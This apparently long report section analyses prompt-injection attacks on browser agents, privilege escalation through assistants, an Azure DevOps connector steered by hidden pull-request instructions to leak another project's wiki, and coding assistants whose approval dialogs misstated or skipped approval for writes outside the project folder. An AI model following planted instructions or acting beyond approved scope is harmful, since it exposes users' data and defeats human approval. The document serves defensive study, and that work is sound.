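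Schneier's argument is about which instructions the model will follow, but developers can still block a class of consequences. If the browser itself refuses to open any signed-in site during a summary, a retest of that rule also covers hostile text that nobody has written yet. If Perplexity instead trained the model or a detector on the April texts, a retest would test the repair only against those texts and perhaps similar ones. A customer who reads "fixed" in a report should therefore ask which kind of repair was made.

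Even a repair to permissions covers only the version that the assessor tested. A new feature can give attackers another way in, and a browser company may change its model several times a year. A single audit is a good way to find serious weaknesses before users are exposed to them, and Trail of Bits found several, but it can't replace testing after launch. Anthropic's red team probes the company's browser agent continuously, according to its *Prompt injection defenses*. Brave's experience with Comet suggests that outside researchers should also take part in this testing, since Perplexity already had a recent audit and a bug bounty when Brave found the July weakness.

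### How browser agents fare in 2026

Attacks on browser agents were still succeeding more than a year after the audit. In June 2026, LayerX tested six AI browsing tools by misleading them about their situation. Horne (2026) reported on 30 June, in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, that all six leaked data and that most of the vendors hadn't fixed the problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, names Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas among the six.

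Browser agents also encounter hostile pages outside the laboratory. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an October study by Perplexity and two universities, examined pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 1.09 million pages, which they had selected because they looked suspicious. Three models classified 58,036 of these as containing an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Because of how the pages were selected, these figures don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter a hostile page.

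They then used these injections against seven models acting as agents in a sandbox, with 1,024 tasks for each model. Unrevised, the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. An automated attacker then revised each injection after seeing why it had failed, for up to 64 attempts in total. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five.

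The first set of figures corresponds roughly to a retest with known attacks, and the second to an attempt by a determined attacker. GPT-5.5 had one of the best results in the first set, with an attack success rate of 0.49%, but failed on nearly two thirds of tasks in the second. A vendor that published only the first figure would badly mislead customers.

The adaptive test favours the attacker, who gets detailed feedback on every failure. An outsider attacking Comet would see less, but could install the browser and practise on their own account. The models also resisted attacks better when the attacker wanted to change something in an application rather than just alter the answer. Sonnet 5 failed on 7.90% of those tasks and GPT-5.5 on 28.52%. Newer models may do better still. The seven models tested did not include Claude Opus 5, which did well in Anthropic's own browser tests.

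Chen and colleagues also found that in 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection as an attack in a separate test. This supports Perplexity's choice to scan content separately, before the agent acts on it. It also means that an assessor can't treat a model's correct identification of a hostile page as evidence that the agent is safe.

The new study includes a detector for screenshots, a year after Brave reported screenshots as a route for attacks. The detector classified 93.36% of screenshots correctly and wrongly flagged 6.08% of the clean ones. If it ran on every page, someone who visited 100 harmless pages a day would see about six false alarms, so the response to an alarm would need to be less disruptive than blocking the page.

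Page scanners are also unlikely to catch attacks that don't come from a page. In *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in September that malicious browser extensions could manipulate Claude in Chrome and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

A deployed product's vulnerability can vary sharply with the kind of attack. In a November test of four browser agents, with 20 trials per attack, *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) found that Comet never recommended the attacker's listing under plain prompt injection but did so in 60% of trials under another kind of attack. Brave's assistant recommended it every time under both. The agents gave bad advice but leaked no mail, so these rates can't be compared with the success of Trail of Bits' exploits.

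*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another November study, examined the effect of the harness, the program that connects a model to a browser, by pairing several open-source harnesses with different models. Attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time overall. That figure includes harmful requests from users as well as hostile pages, so it isn't a rate for prompt injection alone. Commercial agents did better but still had meaningful weaknesses.

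Wu and colleagues gave each agent a harmless version of every task and counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could complete that version. Omitting this check is a common error. It makes an agent that can't navigate to the mailbox look as secure as one that refuses to open it, though the first agent may become vulnerable when it runs on a better model.

The harness, the model and the combination of the two each had a significant effect on security, so the same model could be safer in one browser than in another. The vendor of a product like Comet therefore can't carry over an audit's results when it replaces the model, even if the rest of the browser stays the same. Filtering what the agent sees on a page and tying its plans to the user's original goal both helped against hostile pages.

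## Assistants with more access than the person steering them

In the Comet attacks, a stranger used a web page to exploit the reader's access to email. The person typing to an assistant can also exploit its access, if the assistant's account can reach more than that person is allowed to see. Three public cases cover both situations. The consultancy Kroll explains the problem with simplified examples, Quarkslab attacked a customer's live product, and outside researchers examined a connector that Microsoft offers for its Azure DevOps service. In all three, text from someone with few rights caused an assistant to act with greater authority than that person had, but a fix that works in one case can be useless in another.

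### Access held back only by a prompt

When users inject prompts into their own conversations, the result often looks trivial. Kroll's *LLM Risks* (2024) mentions a user who persuades a model to get a simple sum wrong, which nobody else sees. The firm says it found prompt injection in 92% of its AI security assessments, so a customer needs to know when it matters. According to Kroll, the serious damage comes from combining prompt injection with excessive agency.

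The article's examples are illustrations, not client cases, and Kroll notes that it oversimplified some of them. They don't show how often such an attack works or how many attempts it takes.

In one example, a document-storage website has an assistant that retrieves a user's files. The assistant's account can open every user's documents, and the only safeguard is a system prompt instruction to retrieve just those of the person asking. A user who gets the model to disregard that instruction can read other people's files, which is horizontal privilege escalation. The user doesn't need to hide any text or trick anyone else.

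In another example, a chatbot lets people invite new users by giving their email addresses. It sends the addresses to an internal programming interface that manages accounts and can also assign roles and delete users. Someone who steers the model towards those functions could gain an administrator's powers, which is vertical escalation. Kroll classes this as server-side request forgery, an older web weakness in which an attacker makes a server send requests its developers never intended.

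The article works through the repairs for a third example, an assistant that searches a database but whose account can also change the records. Kroll recommends three layers of defence:

- The system prompt tells the model not to change anything.
- Ordinary code checks each request the model writes and rejects any that would change data.
- The database gives the assistant's account a role without permission to make changes.

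Only the third layer removes the path, much as a read-only token would for the mailbox assistant. The second layer helps, but it must recognise every request that would change a record, and the filter on IBM's issue assistant failed at a similar task.

That repair doesn't work for the document assistant. A read-only role would stop it from altering files, but the harm comes from reading them. The developers also can't remove its access to most of the documents, because it serves all the users and someone will legitimately ask for each file. But it never needs to open one customer's file while answering another customer, so the document store has to identify the user making each request and check that user's right to the file.

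The user's identity has to come from their signed-in session, and the software should attach it to the request. If the model fills in the user's name instead, the user can try to get it to fill in someone else's.

For the invitation chatbot, Kroll recommends that the internal interface validate the requests it receives. The interface has to check whether the person behind the request may assign roles. Checking only the format would not be enough, since a request to make someone an administrator can be correctly formatted. The developers could also give the chatbot a credential that permits only invitations. That would block role changes even when an administrator is using the chatbot and something in the conversation misleads the model.

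### Shared and delegated credentials

The assistants in these examples use a shared credential, a single account through which the application acts for every user. PolicyLayer's *Confused Deputy*, a vendor's reference page, describes the same fault in connectors. A connector holds an administrator's key or a database connection that serves many customers, and doesn't pass the user's identity to the system that carries out the request. One user's agent can then read another user's data.

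With a delegated credential, the user authorises the application to act for them, usually by signing in and granting it a token. If the document assistant presented the token of the customer making the request, the document store would block access to anyone else's files, just as it would if the customer tried to open them directly. The store would need no special handling for language models to do this.

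Developers can reasonably prefer a shared account because they can set it up once, users don't have to grant anything, and it works for jobs that run overnight when nobody is signed in. It is harmless when every user is allowed to see everything the account can reach, as with an assistant that answers questions from a public manual. Problems usually start when someone later connects the account to private data.

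### A chatbot reply that ran as a program

Quarkslab describes a red-team exercise in which its assessors attacked a customer's production application, starting with a low-privileged account and ending with an administrator's. To protect the customer, the firm demonstrates the weaknesses in a mock-up, a fictional medical assistant with a web page, a server and a patient database. The original model is no longer available, so the mock-up uses a substitute. It can therefore illustrate how the attack worked, but not how readily the original model complied.

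The application didn't limit how many prompts a user could send, so the assessors ran a ready-made set of test prompts with a tool called Spikee and looked through the replies for odd behaviour. They first noticed that the chat page would display an image from any web address in a reply. The request for an image can carry information to whoever hosts it, so an attacker who tricked a patient into submitting a prepared message could have obtained a summary of the patient's medical data.

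Quarkslab considered that interesting but looked for something with more impact, and found that the page would also run scripts contained in a reply. A script is a small program that runs in the reader's browser and can access whatever the page can. Web developers call this weakness cross-site scripting. When the script arrives through a model's reply, the fault is insecure output handling, which means using a model's output without validating it enough.

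At this stage the assessors could attack only themselves, because the script ran in their own conversation. Three ordinary web flaws made it much more serious:

- The site had no proper content security policy, the rules by which a site tells browsers which scripts they may run.
- The cookie that kept users signed in lacked the standard settings that protect it, so a script on the page could read it.
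- Each conversation had a predictable address, and the server returned it to any signed-in user without checking whose it was.

If an administrator opened a link to the assessors' conversation, the script ran in the administrator's browser and sent the cookie to the assessors, who could then use the site as that administrator. According to Quarkslab, one click by an administrator was enough to take over the whole platform.

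The model played a small part in this. It repeated text that a user had asked it to repeat. It didn't call a tool, and it had no powerful credential for the assessors to misuse. The missing ownership check would have exposed private conversations even on a site without a model, and the cookie would have been equally weak there.

The model did give the attackers' text a more trusted place on the page. Developers have long known to encode what users type, so that a browser displays it as text instead of running it. A chatbot's reply looks like the company's own writing, so developers can easily forget that a user can largely determine what it contains. A model that refused to repeat script would have slowed the assessors down, but the page would still have run any script that got through.

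Quarkslab ranks the output handling as the most important fix. It advises treating the model as untrusted, and validating and encoding every reply. It also recommends a strict content security policy and proper authorisation checks on shared conversations.

That order of priority seems right. An ownership check would stop one doctor from opening another's conversation, but the firm's examples of possible victims include an administrator who reviews flagged conversations and would probably have permission to open the hostile one. Better cookie settings would keep a script from copying the cookie, but the script could still send requests as the administrator while the page stayed open. Encoding the reply stops the script from running for any reader. The firm doesn't report which repairs the customer made or whether anyone retested them.

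This chain is a good reason to separate findings by cause, as ZwillGen does. If the assessor reports the whole chain as "prompt injection", the customer may pass it to the people who tune the model and not add the missing ownership check.

### A connector that acted as the reviewer

Companies use Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service, to store code, plan work and run automated builds called pipelines. A company can divide its work into projects and give different people access to each. Microsoft's connector lets an AI assistant read and act on this material through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft lists code review as a common use and gives the example of a developer asking the assistant to explain a pull request.

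Researchers at Manifold Security published a flaw in the connector on 21 July 2026, according to *Microsoft Built the Guardrail. It Just Forgot One Door* (2026), an article on the security vendor Secure.com's website. They worked independently, with no customer to agree a scope or receive a report, but they did disclose the flaw to Microsoft.

The connector acted with the permissions of the developer using it, not through a powerful account of its own. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, covers a version that runs on the user's own computer. An older edition of Defra's guidance explains that this version signs in with credentials already stored there. Someone who had read only about the document assistant might have thought this design safe.

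*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes the researchers' demonstration, in which an attacker with access to one project opened a pull request there. The pull request's description contained instructions that the web page didn't display but the connector passed to the model, the same mismatch that IBM's assessors had found in the GitHub issue assistant. A developer with wider access then asked an assistant to review the pull request. The assistant accessed a pipeline and retrieved confidential wiki pages in a second project, then posted what it had found on the attacker's pull request.

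The attacker couldn't open the second project but could read replies to their own pull request. The researchers call this a confused deputy, and it closely resembles Hardy's compiler, which also had permission for everything it did.

The reviewer was allowed to read the wiki and comment on the pull request, so Azure DevOps had no reason to refuse any single request. The Hacker News' *Model Context Protocol* reported in June on Microsoft's research into a related attack, in which a tool's description misled an agent into giving company data to an outsider. That agent also broke no rule, and a default setup might not have raised an alarm because each step looked routine.

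Microsoft's documentation for the local connector gives two assurances that were of little use in the demonstration. The first is that the connector runs locally, so sensitive information never leaves the user's network. The confidential text moved from one Azure DevOps project to another, so where the connector ran made no difference. The second is that users keep full control over what data the assistant can access. The reviewer chose to connect the assistant but had no say in which project it opened during the review.

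### The unprotected tool and Microsoft's response

Microsoft had already given the connector a defence against prompt injection called spotlighting, which marks outside content so that the model can more easily tell it apart from instructions. Underhill reports that the tools returning pipeline and wiki content used spotlighting, but the tool returning pull request descriptions did not.

Adding spotlighting to the missing tool would be sensible and would probably take little work. The researchers point out that spotlighting makes injection harder but doesn't eliminate it, so this attack would be less likely to succeed, but the reviewer would still have wide access. Each tool that returns other people's text needs its own test, because an assessor who had tried hostile text only in the wiki would have found the defence in place and might have assumed that it covered the whole connector.

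Microsoft acknowledged the report and triaged it, which means it had assessed the report and decided how to handle it, but had not necessarily fixed the flaw. About two weeks after the disclosure, Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) announced that a hosted version of the connector was ready for all customers, without mentioning the flaw.

The hosted version signs users in through Entra, Microsoft's identity service, which is good practice but would not have prevented the attack, because the connector had already identified the reviewer correctly. The local version was also still in use, because assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor could not yet connect to the hosted one. Microsoft had recently reorganised the local version's tools to match the hosted version's. Either version might therefore behave differently from the one the researchers tested,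 so a company that relies on the connector should test the version it currently uses.

Microsoft was also adding labels that identify which tools only read, which can be destructive and which interact with the outside world. An assistant could use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. They would be of limited help against this attack, because reading a wiki page changes nothing and posting a comment is not destructive. If the assistant asked only before destructive actions, the reviewer would never have seen an approval request.

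Underhill recommends requiring human approval for access across projects. Approval fits this case much better, because a request to open another project's wiki would stand out during a review, as a request to open the mailbox would have during a Comet summary. Where companies start reviews automatically, nobody is there to ask, so the software should refuse to open the second project.

Defra had reasonably advised against using the connector, then in preview, for unattended, critical production work until it reached general availability. But because this limit depended only on release status, it would have lapsed for the hosted version on 5 August, whether or not Microsoft had repaired the flaw.

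### Where the check belongs

The cases differ most in whose credential did the damage and in which part of the system had the chance to refuse.

| Case | Who supplied the text | Whose credential acted | Where the system checked authorisation | Where it should have checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroll, documents (illustration) | The user | The assistant's, which could open every file | Only in the system prompt | In the document store, for this user and this file |
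| Kroll, invitations (illustration) | The user | The chatbot's, on the internal interface | Nowhere that would stop a steered model | In the interface, for this user and this function |
| Quarkslab (client engagement) | A user with an ordinary account | The administrator's session | On the server, which asked only whether the reader was signed in | On the server, for this reader and this conversation, with encoding of the reply as a separate repair |
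| Azure DevOps (independent research) | Someone with access to one project | The reviewer's | In Azure DevOps, against the reviewer's rights | There, and also against the task the reviewer had set |

The downstream service, which reads the file or changes the account, has to check every request because nothing after it can refuse one. By then the request names a particular file or function, and nothing a user wrote to the model can change the rule the service applies. The service may also receive requests that bypass the model, such as those from the debug interface on IBM's agent-building platform.

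The service has to check permission for each action, not only when the assistant connects, because a valid credential establishes who is calling but not whether that caller may take the action. Even if nobody's rights change, a single conversation can move from a harmless file to a confidential one.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the 28 July revision of MCP moved enforcement from the protocol to companies' own endpoints and developers. Kale, who builds agent systems that connect to business tools, warns that companies which don't adapt will have weaknesses that their network security tools can't detect. The revision also builds in OAuth authorisation, which makes delegated credentials easier to use, but a developer who adopts the revision can still forget to check who owns a file.

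### When acting as the user helps

Delegated credentials would fix the document assistant because it would then act with the rights of the person steering the model. However users prompt the model, they could get only what they can already open. The same applies to the invitation chatbot when an ordinary user is typing.

Checking requests against the user's own rights doesn't help when the text steering the assistant comes from someone else. The Azure DevOps connector already acted as the user, which made the attack worthwhile because the reviewer could open a project that the attacker couldn't. In Quarkslab's case, the assessors obtained the administrator's real session, so a service that checked every request against the administrator's rights would have approved all of theirs.

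Having an assistant act as the user can even be worse than giving it a separate account. Suppose a company gave its review assistant an account that could reach only the project containing the pull request. Every reviewer in that project would share the account, which resembles the fault in Kroll's examples, but the hidden instructions would have achieved very little because Azure DevOps would have blocked access to the second project's wiki. The company would have to maintain an account for each project, and the assistant would lose some useful background from elsewhere. Those drawbacks are probably acceptable for a tool that reads strangers' text all day.

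A more general rule is to allow an action only if the user has the right to take it and the current task needs it. If U is the set of actions open to the user and T is the set that the task requires, the assistant should have only the overlap:

U ∩ T

For the document assistant, U provides most of the restriction, because it excludes other customers' files. For the connector, U contains both projects and T contains only the one under review, so T has to exclude the wiki. A delegated credential supplies U. T has to come from another source, which can't be the model, because the model may already have read the hostile text when it decides what the task needs.

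For a review, the software can work out T from what the developer clicked, since the pull request belongs to a known project. But an open-ended request, such as finding out why a release is late, could legitimately require the assistant to look anywhere. The developers then have to rely on approval steps or on measures such as reducing an agent's tools when untrusted text arrives, as NCC Group advises.

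The difference between U and T also changes how an assessor should test. For the document assistant, a few direct requests to the document store can show whether the repair works. On Azure DevOps, the same direct test would open the wiki, as it should, because the reviewer is allowed to read it. The assessor therefore has to test the whole assistant, using two test projects, a reviewer's account that can open both, and a harmless marker phrase in the second project's wiki. If the phrase turns up on a pull request in the first project, the attack has worked, even though every access check was correct.

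## Approval dialogs in coding assistants

Every access check in the Azure DevOps attack was correct, so only the reviewer could have stopped it. Coding assistants also rely on their users to stop attacks. They edit files, run commands and install software on a developer's own machine, and they would be much less useful if they couldn't. Many assistants therefore keep these abilities but show a dialog that the developer must approve before a consequential action.

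Security researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that approval dialogs in several popular assistants could describe an action inaccurately, so that a developer approved one change and the assistant made another. Six vendors received one set of these findings in early 2026 and disagreed about whether there was anything to fix.

### What a valid approval requires

An approval protects the user only if the person sees the real action and its real target, understands the effect, and approves that action alone, and if nothing changes before it runs. An assessor can put each condition to a product as a question:

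1. Does the dialog show what the software is about to do, or only a description that came from the model or the project? The assessor compares the text on the screen with a record of what changed on the machine.
2. Can an ordinary user predict the result? The assessor asks several users what will be different after they click "yes", then checks their answers.
3. What else does a "yes" permit, and for how long? The assessor approves one harmless action, then requests a similar one with a different target, and later repeats the request in a new session.
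4. Does the software confirm that the action it runs is the one the person saw? If the assessor changes a harmless detail after the approval, the software should refuse to continue.

The timing of the approval button also matters. If it appears after the assistant has changed a file, the user can undo the change but not prevent it. That may be fine for documentation, but it does not protect against a change that gives an attacker access to the machine, because the attacker can use that access before the user undoes the change.

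The fourth question is hard to answer when the action starts another program. A developer who approves running a test script approves a short command, but the script's contents determine what happens. The assessor should check whether a change to the script cancels the approval.

Only the second question concerns the user's abilities. If the dialog names the wrong file, a careful expert will approve the action as readily as a tired beginner, so training users to read more closely would not fix the fault.

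### How six vendors responded

The disagreement became public on 8 July 2026, when the cloud security firm Wiz published *GhostApproval*. Wiz had tested six assistants with a hostile project folder and found that each could change files outside the folder it was supposed to work in. The table gives each vendor's response and what the developer saw in Wiz's test.

| Product | What the developer saw | Vendor's response | Later state |
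|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the change | Accepted as a vulnerability | Fixed on 27 May |
| Cursor | A dialog showing the wrong target | Accepted as a vulnerability | Fixed on 5 June |
| Google Antigravity | A dialog showing the wrong target | Accepted as a vulnerability | Fixed on 22 May |
| Claude Code | A dialog showing the wrong target | Rejected as outside the threat model | Current versions show a warning |
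| Augment | No request for approval | Acknowledged, then described as expected behaviour | No patch planned |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the change | Acknowledged receipt | No fix reported |

The three vendors that issued fixes did so 83 to 98 days after Wiz's report. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a security bulletin from 23 June, confirms the fix to Amazon Q. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) The fix is in version 1.69.0 of the language server, the background program behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. The server updates itself unless a company's network blocks the update.

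The bulletin attributes the flaw to a missing check on whether a file leads outside the trusted folder, and doesn't mention the approval step. Wiz had also found that Amazon Q changed the file first and offered to undo the change afterwards. The bulletin doesn't say whether AWS changed that order, so a customer would have to test whether Amazon Q now asks before it writes.

MITRE's catalogue entry for the Cursor flaw, *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), confirms a fix in version 3.0 but describes a somewhat different failure from the one Wiz reported. In Wiz's account, the developer clicks "accept" on a misleading dialog, whereas in MITRE's the assistant writes outside the folder without any approval. A retest should cover both, since a corrected dialog doesn't help when no dialog appears. An assessment added to the entry on 25 June recorded no exploitation, but that was before Wiz published the details.

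There is less evidence for Google's fix, and it comes mainly from Wiz, which Google owns, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*. When Wiz published, Google was still deciding whether to issue a CVE.

Augment acknowledged the report in February and promised an update. *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, by the security consultant clinesec, cites an SC Media report in which an Augment spokesperson said, after the disclosure, that the company had reproduced the findings, considered the behaviour expected and would not issue a patch. Augment's refusal is harder to defend than Anthropic's, because Anthropic could point to a dialog that the user had approved, while in Wiz's test Augment read and changed files outside the folder without asking.

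Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 113 days to acknowledge the report. According to clinesec, the company had not shipped a fix by the time of writing and did not answer press inquiries.

### Why Anthropic called it out of scope

Anthropic replied to Wiz on 15 February, the day after receiving the report, and closed the report. Anthropic said the scenario fell outside Claude Code's threat model, which sets out the attackers and situations the product should withstand. When users first start Claude Code in a folder, they must confirm that they trust the folder. The user in Wiz's scenario had done so and had then approved the edit. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* summarises Anthropic's argument as holding such a user responsible for the decision.

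There are serious arguments for Anthropic's position. Developers routinely run a project's own build and test scripts, which can usually do anything the developer can. An attacker who controls a project that the developer trusts may therefore have easier ways to take over the machine than a misleading dialog. A vendor also has to limit what it is responsible for. If trusting a folder transferred no responsibility to the user, every hostile project that harmed someone would count as a vulnerability in the assistant. Weng (2026) notes in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that the vendors who received the security firm Checkmarx's earlier disclosure about forged dialogs, published in 2025, also placed it outside their threat models.

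Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information. The user agreed to edit a project settings file, not to change a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. In Wiz's test, Claude Code had already identified the real target in its reasoning, but the dialog left it out.

The folder question can't make up for this, because trusting a folder doesn't mean accepting every later action. Claude Code still asks about individual edits, presumably because Anthropic expects users to trust a project but object to particular changes. The developers of IBM's issue assistant relied on a broader version of the argument that one approval covers later actions when they treated a tag as consent to everything the agent did.

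Claude Code requires users to confirm that they trust a folder before they can start, but people often open an unfamiliar project in an assistant because they want help understanding it. Many will say yes without checking anything because they want to begin.

AWS took a different position on a second flaw covered in its bulletin, CVE-2026-12957. Opening a hostile project could run commands from the project's configuration files, but only if the user trusted the folder when prompted. AWS still issued a CVE and a fix.

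Anthropic's best point is the one about build scripts, but it applies only to developers who run the project's code. A developer who distrusts a project might refuse to run its scripts and approve only small edits after reading each dialog. This is how the approval step is meant to be used, and the attack in Wiz's scenario would still have worked. Wiz therefore has the better argument about the dialog, whatever the vendor calls the fault. Anthropic's position is still reasonable for harm that a trusted project does inside its own folder.

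After Augment's later statement, three of the six vendors had fixed the behaviour, two had declined to call it a vulnerability and one had taken no public position. Wiz also argues that the majority of vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only half did. Wiz has commercial interests here too, since it sells a product that detects this kind of attack and its owner makes a competing assistant.

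### When Claude Code began to warn users

Wiz reported that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onwards identify the real target and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. At first it was unclear whether Wiz's report had prompted the warning. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that, after an internal review, it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report arrived. It also said that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

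clinesec concludes from this account that Anthropic's engineers were ahead of the researchers, while the people handling disclosures still put responsibility on the user. But the version numbers don't fit that story well. Wiz lists 2.1.42 as the version it tested, which is later than 2.1.32, yet its test produced a dialog that only asked whether to edit the project settings file. Either the early warning didn't cover this case, or it failed to appear, or Wiz recorded the wrong version. Neither company has explained the discrepancy. Testing both versions could probably settle it quickly.

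The added warning suggests that Anthropic thought users would want to know the real target before deciding. It doesn't mean Anthropic conceded the dispute, because companies often improve products in ways they don't feel obliged to. People using Claude Code today mainly need to know whether their installed version shows the warning every time an edit would leave the folder.

### The consent integrity proposal

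Five weeks before Wiz's disclosure, Weng proposed the term "consent integrity" for a property these dialogs lacked. A system has it if the action a person approves is the action that runs. The idea comes from digital signatures, where the document on the screen must match the document that the signature covers. Some cryptocurrency hardware wallets apply it by showing the actual payment details on their own small screen, even if someone has tampered with the computer.

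Coding assistants make informed approval harder in two ways. The agent describes the action to the user, and an attacker may already be manipulating the agent. A command may also be hard for anyone to read, unlike a payment, which consists of an amount and a recipient. Something has to translate the command for the user without relying on the agent's explanation.

Weng's full definition has four requirements:

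- A trusted program outside the agent works out the description from the action itself.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as sending data over the network, reading passwords, deleting something permanently or writing outside the trusted folder.
- The agent can't draw over the dialog or answer it.
- An approval covers one exact action, and the system refuses any other.

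No program can explain every command, so Weng also gives a weaker version that developers could build. When the trusted program can't determine what an action does, it must show a warning that the action is unclear and may not present it as safe. This is meant to prevent a "silent approval bypass", in which a dangerous action runs after the user received neither the relevant fact nor that warning.

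The mechanism is a mediator, a program that intercepts each action the agent tries to take on the computer. It undoes common disguises, reads any local script the action would start, and lists the security facts it finds. The agent's own description may appear beside them, labelled as untrusted. When the user agrees, the mediator stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the action, and compares it with the hash of whatever the agent then tries to run. The mediator also records where files came from. If it has already examined a file the agent wrote, it doesn't need to request approval again when the agent runs it, but it treats a program downloaded from the internet as untrusted.

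In principle, this would cover the failures in Wiz's tests, because the facts to display include writing outside the folder, and no change would reach the disk before the mediator had handled it. File edits are also easier to handle than commands. An assistant's own editing tool opens a specific file, so the vendor can look up the real target without interpreting a command. Wiz recommends this lookup, along with a prominent warning when the target lies outside the folder.

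### What the prototype achieved

Weng built part of the mediator in about 500 lines of Python. The prototype analyses actions, produces the descriptions and matches approvals to actions. It doesn't intercept anything on a real machine or protect the dialog from the agent, and Weng assumes both are in place. Weng tested the prototype with a stand-in program instead of a commercial assistant.

The prototype explained 17 of 22 malicious cases that Weng had written or selected, and flagged the other five as unclear. A comparison system that relied on the agent's descriptions approved all 22. The prototype raised no false alarms on ten harmless workflows and refused all three actions that changed after approval. Weng discounts these results because the same person designed both the test and the program. An earlier version had scored perfectly on its own test but missed common kinds of misuse.

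The more useful results come from two public catalogues compiled by other people. GTFOBins, which lists ways to misuse ordinary programs, provided 1,330 commands. The tldr-pages project, which lists normal uses of 6,503 tools, provided 28,798.

| Prototype's response | Misuse (1,330 commands) | Normal use (28,798 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asked, saying it could not inspect the command | 59.5% | 87.0% |
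| Did not ask | 10.0% | 4.1% |

In Weng's headline result, the prototype flagged 90% of the misuse. But in about two thirds of those cases, the user would have learned only that the mediator couldn't explain the command. Users would see the same message for 87% of normal commands, so it would be almost no help in deciding whether to refuse. Warnings that named a specific danger were much more informative, because they appeared more than three times as often for misuse as for normal use.

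The prototype let through a larger share of the misuse than of the normal commands, partly because the catalogues differ. The misuse catalogue covers 478 programs, many of them common ones on the prototype's list of trusted tools, while the normal catalogue includes thousands of tools that aren't on the list. That alone caused most of the "could not inspect" results for normal use. A developer's assistant probably uses a few common tools most of the time, so it would prompt for approval less often in practice than these figures suggest.

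The 10% that passed may also be less serious than it looks. Weng classes 85 of those 133 commands as writes to temporary folders and eight as harmless in themselves. Another 19 would become dangerous only when a later step used the file, and the mediator might catch them then. The mediator simply missed the remaining 21, which make up 1.6% of the misuse catalogue, but an attacker who knew about them would use only those.

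According to Weng, a longer trusted list means fewer prompts for the user but lets more misuse through, because an attacker can misuse a trusted tool. With a shorter list, the user has to answer prompts about nearly everything. Better analysis helps somewhat, since adding one missing rule and broadening two others reduced silent passes from 15% to 10%. Weng doesn't think a mediator that only examines commands can avoid this tradeoff entirely.

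### Approval fatigue

Weng's figures describe how often a program would interrupt someone, but not how the person would respond, because the study had no human participants. Weng expects people to get used to frequent requests, which is plausible, and leaves to future research whether they understand an accurate dialog. Wiz tested the assistants, not their users.

Users' approval rate is easy for vendors to measure, but it is a weaker indicator of safety than it seems. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who reads every dialog and never makes a mistake approves 99.9% of requests, compared with 100% for a user who approves everything without reading. Users also refuse requests that are harmless but unhelpful, so a careless user of a poor assistant could have a lower approval rate than a careful user of a good one.

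A better test would add a few harmless requests that plainly don't belong to the task, such as opening a dummy file in an unrelated folder, and count how many people approve them. The dialogs would have to describe the requests accurately, since otherwise users might approve them because they were misled, not because they were inattentive. The requests would ideally come late in a normal working day. Even a small trial could be informative. If 12 of 30 developers approved such a request, the true share would probably be between about 25% and 58%. That range is wide, but even 25% would be too high to rely on the dialog as a main barrier.

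Asking less often can make people safer. Let s be the share of harmful actions that trigger a dialog and q the chance that the user refuses one when it appears. The approval step then stops this share of harmful actions:

s × q

Suppose an assistant runs 200 commands a day and asks for approval of 192 of them, the prototype's rate in normal use. It might ask about 90% of harmful actions (s), but if the user is so worn out that they refuse only 20% of those (q), the approval step stops 18% of harmful actions. Another assistant asks 20 times a day and asks about only 60% of harmful actions. If its user still reads the dialogs carefully and refuses 60% of those actions, the approval step stops 36%, twice as many. The values of q are invented, and the result depends entirely on them. A vendor that has measured only s therefore can't claim that adding dialogs makes its product safer.

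Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of dialogs by letting a classifier decide which actions need one and approve the rest in the user's place. Weng cites an independent stress test which found that the classifier missed a substantial share of risky actions, and many more when the user's instructions left the scope of the task unclear. Those are the cases in which the developer's own judgment would be most useful. The classifier may still do better than a user who has stopped reading the dialogs, but testing that would require giving both the same actions to review.

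Dialogs are safer to remove for actions the developer can reverse. If an assistant edits a file inside the project and the project keeps earlier versions, reviewing the change afterwards is usually enough, and asking first wastes the developer's attention. Windsurf's order of events would be acceptable there, but it was a mistake to use it for a file outside the project, where the change could take effect immediately.

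The assistant can treat changes inside and outside the project folder differently only if its software can determine each change's actual target. Displaying that target therefore helps with fatigue as well as deception. A vendor whose software identifies targets correctly could drop most of the routine questions about project files and reserve a distinct-looking dialog for the few actions that reach outside the folder. The developer would still have to review the project's code before running it, since a harmful edit inside the folder can cause damage later.

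## NCC Group's tests and the design changes it recommends

Even an accurate approval dialog depends on a person noticing that something is wrong, and the model still has every tool it would need to do harm. NCC Group recommends removing dangerous tools whenever a model reads text from someone who shouldn't be able to use those tools. David Brauchler, who leads the firm's AI security practice, presented this advice and some of the test results behind it in August 2025 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

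### What the firm found

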